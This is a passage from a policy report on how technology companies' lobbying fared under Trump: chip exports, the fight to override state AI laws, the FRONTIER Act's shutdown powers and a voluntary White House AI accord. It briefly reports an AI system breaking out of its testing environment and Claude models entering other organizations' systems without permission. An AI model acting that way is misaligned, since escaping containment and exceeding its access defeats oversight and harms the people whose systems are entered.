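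Nvidia and AMD asked the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). They did not succeed. Scott first endorsed the measures on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported on December 9 that the bill tightens limits on chip exports to China.

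The OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave BIS free to license the H200 case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act would not block any sales Nvidia can legally make today, but the company would lose the chance to persuade Trump to allow Blackwell next.

### Which explanation fits

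The table sets Huang's known contacts with Trump beside the main decisions.

| Decision | Huang's contact with Trump | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Fundraising dinner days earlier | Lost its main legal AI chip for China |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Meeting four days earlier | Regained permission to sell it |
| 15 percent share, August 2025 | Meeting days earlier | Got licenses, at a price |
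| H200 approval, December 2025 | Meeting five days earlier | Could sell a much stronger chip, at a higher price |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Two phone calls during his absence as chief executive | Needed licenses for more sales outside China |

The timing of the three favorable decisions, each soon after a meeting, is weaker evidence that access helped than it looks. The Republican operative who spoke to Transformer said Huang was at the White House "constantly", so almost any decision would have come soon after a meeting. The details of the decisions are better evidence. By Trump's own account, Huang bargained the government's share down from 20 percent to 15, so at least one conversation changed the terms of a decision. Officials also adopted Huang's argument about Huawei, and Trump approved a stronger chip days after Huang explained why weaker ones would not sell.

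There were also limits to what Nvidia gained from Huang's access to the administration. Trump called Huang twice while he was away from Nvidia in November 2026, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Trump evidently still liked Huang, but that same month the administration issued a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted and that hurt Nvidia's business.

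Conviction explains what Nvidia failed to get better than it explains what Nvidia got. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton said the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American innovators, and on Blackwell that is true. But on older chips, the administration stopped a sale that Biden had allowed, restored it three months later, and then approved a far more powerful chip. The revenue shares fit poorly with either side of the strategic argument, because a 25 percent charge makes American chips less attractive to Huawei's customers and a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous sale safer. Trump may have believed in making deals, including the one for magnets, which would explain the charges better than any view about China.

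The evidence that money bought these decisions is weaker. The dinner did not prevent the April halt. Nvidia's lobbying budget was falling when Trump approved the H200, and it was higher in 2026, when the company was losing in Congress. Transformer's anonymous industry source pointed to Nvidia's $20 billion deal in late December 2025 with the chip startup Groq, in which Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm had a stake. But the deal came after the H200 announcement, and the same source doubted that the president knew about the connection. Nvidia also had an obvious business interest in a rival chip designer's technology. The deal could still have rewarded the H200 decision or encouraged future ones, but nobody has produced evidence that it did either.

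Nvidia had good reason to lobby harder when its Chinese sales were at risk, which fits the theory that spending follows policy. That risk explains why Nvidia built up its Washington office, but not why Trump changed his mind. Huang's access to him is the best explanation for the change, though the trade talks are a strong alternative for July 2025. The influence of both depended on the president's freedom to decide who could buy which chip, and the OVERWATCH Act would take away part of that freedom.

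## State AI laws and the effort to override them

Trump could let Nvidia sell chips to China because his administration writes the export rules, but he cannot remove a law passed by California or New York. Only Congress, a court or the state itself can do that, so companies that wanted relief from state AI laws needed more than the president's support.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI made its request in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI plan. The company counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states so far that year and proposed giving developers relief from state rules if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Meta complained that a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations threatened investment. Andreessen Horowitz said the cost of complying with many laws falls hardest on start-ups. It wanted Congress to govern how companies develop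 AI models and the states to punish harmful uses. Trade groups including TechNet, NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce also wanted a single national rule.

By mid-2026, only three states had passed laws aimed specifically at developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, although the companies often spoke of 50 sets of rules. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

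| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

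The rules do differ, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both California's and New York's deadlines. The start-up argument is also weak for these laws. New York's, for example, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The argument is stronger for some other state laws, which reach beyond the big AI companies. California's AB 2013 makes developers post summaries of their training data. It has no size threshold, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, points out that start-ups and open-source developers have to comply just as the largest laboratories do. Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination" required businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to avoid discriminating.

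The companies had already done fairly well in the state capitals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills through June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a tougher safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul had the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act cut from $10 million to $1 million. The laws the industry wanted Congress to override were therefore acceptable to it, and Anthropic had endorsed California's law.

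### The case for leaving the states alone

Opponents mainly objected that Congress had no law to replace the state ones. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, writes that the ban proposed in 2025 would have overridden all state laws specific to AI and replaced them "with essentially nothing". A company could still have been sued under ordinary laws on fraud or negligence, but nobody could have required it to publish a safety plan or report an accident.

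Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed that ban, as did 17 Republican governors, who objected to Washington taking power from the states. Consumer groups feared losing laws on deepfakes, children's chatbots and automated decisions about who gets a job or an apartment. Alvarez (2025) argued against both a temporary ban and a permanent override in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

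The industry's best reply is that a developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so California's legislature can end up making policy for the whole country. That is a good reason for a national law, and many critics wanted one too, but they disagreed with the companies about whether states should have to stop regulating AI before Congress passed one.

### Two failures in Congress

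In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote. It included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Under budget rules, the Senate could pass the bill with a simple majority, but those rules exclude provisions that don't affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

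Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and performers. She abandoned it a day later, after child safety advocates and others said the exemptions were too weak. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

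That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban was going to lose once the compromise collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, the industry and a committee chairman had worked on the measure for weeks and could not hold a majority in a Republican-controlled Senate.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans made a second attempt in November, circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They preferred to attach it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and so attracts proposals that might fail alone. Alvarez notes that Trump endorsed the idea on social media the day after news of the plan came out.

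The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a November 26 letter in which lawmakers told the leaders of both chambers that they strongly opposed "a sweeping moratorium" in the defense bill and also opposed an executive order that the White House was known to be drafting. In early December the leaders released a final bill that included neither the override nor the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia therefore got what it wanted from the negotiations, while Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz did not. Nvidia had an easier task because it needed Congress to leave a provision out.

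### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025, days after the defense bill came out without an override. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told his administration to curb the most onerous state laws until Congress passed such a standard. He thus acknowledged that the real remedy had to come from Congress.

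The table shows what he told each agency to do and what stands between that step and the end of a state law.

| Step | What Trump ordered | Why the state law remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The Justice Department forms a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws | A judge must agree that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law |
| A list of onerous laws | The Commerce Department publishes one within 90 days | The list has no legal effect of its own |
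| Broadband money | States on the list lose some remaining funds from a federal broadband program | A state can keep its law and give up the money |
| Other grants | Agencies consider giving grants only to states that pass no conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce one | The state can refuse the grant or challenge the condition |
| Disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission considers a national one that would override state rules | The commission must adopt a rule and show that it has power over AI developers |
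| Deception policy | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law overrides state laws that alter a model's truthful answers | A policy statement gives the agency's view, and courts can reject it |

The lawsuits are the most direct threat. Trump suggested arguing that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders, which the Constitution limits. But almost any law on products sold nationally affects companies elsewhere, and the Supreme Court has lately been unwilling to strike laws down for that reason alone. Trump also suggested arguing that forcing companies to disclose information can violate their freedom of speech. That argument is more dangerous to laws like California's, which consist largely of disclosure requirements.

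The broadband threat used the same method Cruz had tried in the Senate, but with less legal authority. Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states, but an agency has much less freedom to add conditions to money Congress has already provided. Trump seems to have recognized this, because he limited the penalty to what federal law allows. The penalty also covers only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks, so it matters less to states with little left over.

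The FTC's part rests on the unusual theory that a state law forcing a model to give false answers requires companies to violate the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Trump's example was Colorado's discrimination law, which he said might push models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. Even if a court accepted this theory, it wouldn't affect the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because a company can publish its safety framework and report an accident without changing its model's answers.

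Trump also told his advisers to write a proposal for Congress. It could not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, the state's own use of AI, or computing infrastructure such as data centers, apart from general permitting reforms. These exceptions address complaints that had helped defeat the Senate ban. But they apply only to the proposal, so the Justice Department could still sue a state over a law on children's chatbots.

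The order's arguments resemble those of Andreessen Horowitz, including the emphasis on start-ups and interstate commerce. This suggests that lobbying may have shaped the order, but David Sacks came from venture capital and could have reached the same views without it. The order directed him to advise on the lawsuits, the list, the grants and the work of both commissions, and to write the legislative proposal with the president's science adviser.

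### What the order changed

The Justice Department created its task force, one of several federal actions that AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists as results of the order. On March 20, 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, which asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI developers. States could keep enforcing their laws while Congress considered the request.

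The clearest retreat by a state came in May, when Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one before the original had taken effect. Trump's order may have contributed, since Colorado's law was the only one he singled out in it, but the law was already in trouble. Governor Jared Polis had misgivings when he signed it in 2024 and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025, months before the order, they postponed it to June 2026. Local businesses had also lobbied against it, so the companies in the $109 million tally weren't solely responsible for its replacement.

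The FTC proposed its policy statement in July, about four months after Trump's deadline. By then Colorado had dropped the law that best fitted the theory.

Other states still enacted AI laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order, and the state had opened registration for large developers by November 2026. Illinois passed its law while the order was in force and included the audits that California and New York had left out. The order did little to deter the states most determined to regulate AI. It may have deterred others, but bills that legislators decided not to introduce are hard to count.

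### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

By 2026 the debate in Congress had moved from whether to override state AI laws to what the states and the public should get in return. On June 4 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban, while Trahan wanted more oversight of AI companies.

Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office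 that tests models.

The law firm DLA Piper thought the draft could override all three frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan's office listed California's training-data law among those the draft would override, along with part of a law requiring large companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would have written voluntary standards to replace the watermark requirement.

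Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass the draft as written but thought a version with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent start.

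The sponsors moved in that direction on July 23, when they introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier rules as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements increase with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The largest companies would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, seven weeks of feedback led to a narrower override of state law.

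The bill would give Washington far more power over AI companies than any state has claimed. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model, or its use inside the company that made it, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would work in two stages:

- The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close for that. It could also ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide.
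- A final order could follow for 90 days, and the secretary could renew it if new findings supported it. The company could challenge it in a federal court in Washington, but suing would not automatically suspend the order.

The restrictions would normally cover modified versions of the model too, so a company could not escape them by retraining it slightly.

Other provisions are more lenient. Auditors' reports to the government would be exempt from public records requests. Licensed auditors would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Someone who suffered serious physical injury could sue, but would have to prove willful misconduct and could not win against an auditor that had followed the rules. This protection weakens auditors' incentive to be thorough, though supporters may think nobody would take on the work without it.

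Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The quote comes from Trahan's own collection of endorsements, where some supporters also expressed reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. An agency can take years to write rules and license auditors, and a developer might have no oversight in the meantime. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also criticized the override. It added that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which would make it weaker than California's law in that respect.

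The bill's supporters gained an argument in the week of its introduction, when an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. The announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited the breakout as a reason for mandatory reporting. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by pressing for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI by mid-September but expected progress to be slow.

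On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan released a summary of an updated version that would let stricter state laws stand. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised the full text later. Companies would have to meet a national minimum and obey any state law that went further, so they would not get the single set of rules they had spent almost two years asking for.

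Bills that haven't passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Trahan's party will then control the House, and she will have less reason to agree to override state AI laws in exchange for Republican votes. She will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### The White House accord

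While Congress worked on binding rules, the companies agreed to voluntary ones. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies building or running frontier models should have:

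- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including any help it could give with cyber, biological or chemical attacks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

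The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The first layer includes preventing models from breaking into other systems. Among the signatories, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no deadlines for the audits and no penalty for skipping them, and it leaves open whether the commitments should become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

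The accord does not affect state laws either, and from 2028 Illinois will require the kind of outside audit that the signatories promised voluntarily. It could even help the states, because a company that has publicly accepted audits will find it harder to argue in court or in a legislature that they are an unreasonable burden. The accord's value to the companies is mostly political, since they can point to it when someone proposes a federal mandate. It also lets Trump say he has acted.

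### What the industry won and lost

The companies won the president's support, an order that put pressure on the states, and a voluntary accord when public alarm might have produced something stricter. As of December 2026, there was also no federal law regulating frontier models, although Congress passes few major laws and might not have passed one even without the lobbying. The companies did not get the override they wanted. California's law is in force, New York's and Illinois's are about to be, and no federal action has repealed any of them.

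The terms on offer in Congress also got worse for the companies. In 2025, they were offered a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules in return. A year later, a three-year freeze came with regular audits, and by July the offer was a narrower override combined with government power to shut down a model. Trahan's latest proposal would barely restrain the states. A company that expected this would have done better to accept a compromise in 2025, when its opponents were weaker.

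This record is evidence against the idea that lobbying money buys policy. The companies seeking an override had far bigger budgets than the consumer groups opposing it, yet they lost in a Congress controlled by the president's party. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban, but Anthropic was then spending far less on lobbying than Meta. Money may have mattered more in the states, where the companies' opposition helped defeat or weaken the toughest bills.

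Access explains the executive order better, since Sacks helped run the policy from inside the White House. The order went as far as the president could go alone, and the industry's gains largely stopped there. Executives who can call Trump still have to deal with governors, attorneys general and senators who answer to other voters.

Trump could have issued the same order out of his own convictions. He disliked regulation and saw AI as a race with China, and he publicly demanded a national standard while the defense bill was still under negotiation. But in July 2025, weeks after the Senate vote, he had promised in his AI Action Plan to respect prudent state laws, and by December he was telling the Justice Department to sue states. His position may have hardened in those five months because of lobbying, advice from Sacks, or California's new law, which Newsom signed in September.

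The companies' behavior best fits the theory that they spend in response to threats. Hundreds of state bills gave them a reason to expand their Washington offices, and they had reason to keep spending after each defeat because the threat remained. The theory also explains why Meta put money into state elections.

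## Gains and losses of other companies that lobbied

As with chip exports and state AI laws, companies that spent more on lobbying did not reliably get more of what they wanted on other issues. OpenAI and Apple increased their spending in 2025 and got some of what they wanted, but ByteDance won a reprieve for TikTok while cutting its lobbying budget by a fifth. Meta had the largest budget and still had to pay state governments about $17 billion.

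### OpenAI and its data centers

Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. Sam Altman announced it beside Trump at the White House the day after the inauguration. Trump was already moving to speed up the siting, permitting and funding of such projects, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI's lobbying budget grew by 70 percent that year, and the company hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy.

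A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and its developer may wait years for permits and a grid connection. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. He told agencies to offer federal land for big projects, exempt more of them from full environmental reviews, and look for ways to support them financially. In October his energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the federal electricity regulator to write rules for connecting large users to the grid faster.

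OpenAI wanted this help, but any company building on that scale could use it, including OpenAI's rivals. Biden had also ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers in his last week in office. He and Trump disagreed about most AI policy, but both wanted the data centers built, so OpenAI would probably have received much of the help even without lobbying. States and localities also control much of what a developer needs, and voters rejected data centers in nearly every ballot measure on them in November 2026.

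OpenAI did worse when it asked for money. In October 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House science office about a tax credit that covers 35 percent of what a company spends on a chip factory. He suggested that the administration work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centers, AI servers and electrical equipment such as transformers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If $100 billion of Stargate's spending had qualified, the credit would have been worth $35 billion. Congress does not appear to have made the change.

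Days after that letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop", which many people took to mean a government promise to cover losses on the company's borrowing. She soon wrote that the word had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks ruled out a bailout, writing that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place", as TechCrunch reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. He said the government instead wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. Other officials said the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

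Altman also denied wanting government guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but repeated the request for the tax credit that Friday, according to DZRH News' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren questioned whether OpenAI's actions matched Altman's claim that he didn't want a bailout. A tax credit differs from a bailout because a company gets it for building something, whether or not it is in trouble, but both cost taxpayers a lot.

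The administration gave OpenAI the help that cost the government little and served the administration's own plans. It refused the guarantee about two months after Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., so the donation did not secure everything the company might have wanted.

### Apple's tariff exemption

Apple assembles most of its products in China. In early April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to more than 100 percent, and within days the administration exempted smartphones, computers and some other electronics from the new tariffs. The exemption covered other manufacturers' products as well as Apple's, though *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes it as an exemption for Apple's products. An earlier 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods remained in place.

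Apple spent 28 percent more on lobbying in 2025 than in 2024, but the tariff exemption came early in the year. Tim Cook's direct access to Trump is a more likely influence than the extra spending. The administration also had a strong reason of its own to grant the exemption, because a tariff that doubled the price of phones would have angered voters.

In August Apple pledged to spend $600 billion in the United States over four years. At the same event, Trump said he would put a 100 percent tariff on imported chips but spare companies building in the country, including Apple. Apple had already announced $500 billion of that sum in February, before the new tariffs, so the pledge was less of a return for the April exemption than it appears. Companies often count spending they had already planned in such pledges, so the extra cost to Apple may have been small. Trump could still present the pledge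 as proof that his tariffs were bringing factories home, which was more useful to him than anything Apple's lobbyists could offer.

### TikTok and other companies that cut their budgets

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, wanted to keep the app running in the United States, preferably without selling it. It spent a record $10.4 million on lobbying in 2024, but Congress passed a law that year requiring it to sell TikTok or see the app banned. In 2025 it spent $8.3 million and employed 42 lobbyists. Trump signed five executive orders on TikTok that year, which kept the app running by repeatedly postponing the deadline and then approved the outline of a sale.

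ByteDance finalized the sale in January 2026. The new American company's majority owners include Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati-backed investor MGX, according to Issue One. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent, about as much as the law allowed. It gained a year's delay and a buyer the president approved of, but lost control of the business.

ByteDance's lobbying is unlikely to be the main reason for the delays. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he opposed a ban during the 2024 campaign and credited the app with helping him reach young voters. Jeff Yass, a ByteDance investor, was one of the largest Republican donors. TikTok was also a subject in Trump's trade talks with China, so he had a reason to keep the app available while he bargained.

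ByteDance's spending fell further, from $2.8 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, ByteDance and the new American company together spent $1.88 million, including $740,000 by the American company (Issue One). ByteDance spent most when Congress was about to act against it and less once the president had helped it, which fits the theory that threats drive lobbying.

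Oracle cut its lobbying budget slightly in 2025 and gained part of TikTok. Intel cut its budget substantially, and that August the government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, but he softened after the two men met. It is doubtful that Intel gained from the deal, because it gave up shares for money from federal awards it had already won and had expected to receive without giving up any.

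### Meta's hearing and its losses in court

In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive platforms that harmed children, and a New Mexico jury held Meta liable for endangering children. In May, Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, invited Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and the heads of TikTok and Snap to testify about children's safety online, according to the Miami Herald's *Tech CEOs invited to US Capitol to testify about children's online safety*.

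Issue One says the White House stepped in "to spare" Zuckerberg and Pichai from testifying. This claim rests on a Politico report that cited five anonymous sources. In Politico's account, as relayed by the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai reportedly spared from tough Senate hearing*, Grassley agreed to question lower-ranking executives in exchange for the administration's support for his bills against online child exploitation. The Macedonian newspaper Vecer (2026), summarizing the same report, says the heads of Instagram and YouTube were to appear at a hearing tentatively set for July 28. The witness list was not final, and the committee could still have subpoenaed the chief executives.

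A White House representative told Politico that the administration supported the main bill because it would strengthen the laws against exploiting children online, create new crimes and revise sentencing guidelines. Grassley's spokesperson said the senator cared more about getting the bill signed than about clicks and attention. Even if both explanations are true, the deal could have helped Meta. Meta's representatives had met White House staff in late May and early June, and Vecer reports that it was still trying to send someone even more junior.

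Meta declined to comment. Pichai benefited from the White House's intervention, but Google said it had not contacted the White House about the hearing or asked it to intervene. Google's representatives had, however, told Senate staff they worried the hearing would bring more bad publicity.

Meta's gain was small next to its losses. In August, a week into a trial in Oakland, it agreed to pay $17 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives a slightly lower maximum. The proposed terms include limits on children's daily use, age checks, and no push notifications during school hours.

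Meta's settlement payment is about 650 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025, though only about 8 percent of its revenue that year. The settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying before a jury, which he had expected to do. The White House could help him with a Senate committee but had no authority over state attorneys general from both parties, 29 of whom had sued in 2023.

Congress could have protected Meta from many such cases. Issue One says the company tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act giving the industry immunity from claims about children's safety and privacy. In June the House passed a version of the bill that did not require companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, but in August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package with that requirement (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules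 Advance in US Senate*). Meta could count the House bill as a partial success, but when it settled with the states it had not secured the immunity that Issue One says it sought.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million (Digi.no). During that time, it had the worst dispute with the government of any large American AI company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude the company from defense work.

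Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

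Anthropic's larger lobbying budget did not end the dispute. The company had refused to drop conditions that the military would not accept, and hiring more lobbyists could not resolve that disagreement. The lobbying did not necessarily fail or make things worse, because Anthropic was also lobbying on several other subjects. The company still had access to the White House, where Dario Amodei signed Trump's AI safety accord four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic.

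### Antitrust cases and the Federal Trade Commission

The Trump administration has dropped or settled some investigations, as Tech Oversight complains, but several of the biggest cases against technology companies went ahead. Most began before Trump returned to office, so officials only had to let them continue, though they could have dropped or settled them.

The Justice Department had already proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search. Under Trump, the department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies but kept asking the court to make Google sell the Chrome browser. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order that sale. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thanked Trump, although his administration had asked for the sale. The department had won a second case in April 2025, over Google's advertising technology, and then sought to break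 up that business.

Meta also failed to get a settlement before trial in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawsuit to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg lobbied the White House for one, The Wall Street Journal reported, but the trial opened in April 2025 as planned. Meta won that November because the judge found that the FTC had not proved the company currently held a monopoly, and the FTC appealed. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to cancel. The Justice Department also continued its 2024 antitrust case against Apple after a judge refused to dismiss it.

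In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both companies had just set quarterly lobbying records. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, so the investigation may come to nothing. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, so it is hard to argue that the agency was acting against the president's wishes.

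### Spending and outcomes compared

The table compares each company's federal lobbying with its main gains and setbacks. The spending figures are for 2025, except Anthropic's.

| Company | Lobbying spending | What it sought | Main gain | Main setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million, up 8% | Less exposure to child safety claims | Grassley's agreement to hear a lower-ranking executive, June 2026 | Two jury verdicts and a $17 billion settlement, 2026 |
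| Amazon | About $17.8 million, roughly level | Priority for American buyers of AI chips | Faster data center permits, 2025 | Loss of the GAIN AI Act and a $2.5 billion FTC settlement, 2025 |
| Google | $13.1 million, up 8% | Milder antitrust penalties | Kept Chrome by a judge's decision, September 2025 | Second monopoly ruling, April 2025 |
| Apple | $10 million, up 28% | Relief from tariffs | Exemption for phones and computers, April 2025 | Antitrust case continued |
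| ByteDance | $8.3 million, down 20% | Survival of TikTok in the United States | Repeated delays, 2025 | Loss of control over the US business, January 2026 |
| OpenAI | $3 million, up 70% | Faster data center construction and a tax credit | Federal land and quicker permits, 2025 | No extension of the tax credit |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, nearly triple | Limits on military use of Claude | A court win in California, August 2026 | Appeals court loss, September 2026 |

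These cases show that the bigger spender doesn't always win, but they don't show that lobbying had no effect, because nobody can observe how the same company would have fared in the same year with a different budget. Meta might have faced harsher laws if it had spent nothing, and ByteDance might have kept control of TikTok if it had spent twice as much.

The comparison also depends heavily on ByteDance, the only company in the table that clearly cut its spending. If the forced sale counts as a defeat, which is a reasonable view, the same case could also support the argument that spending less on lobbying hurts companies.

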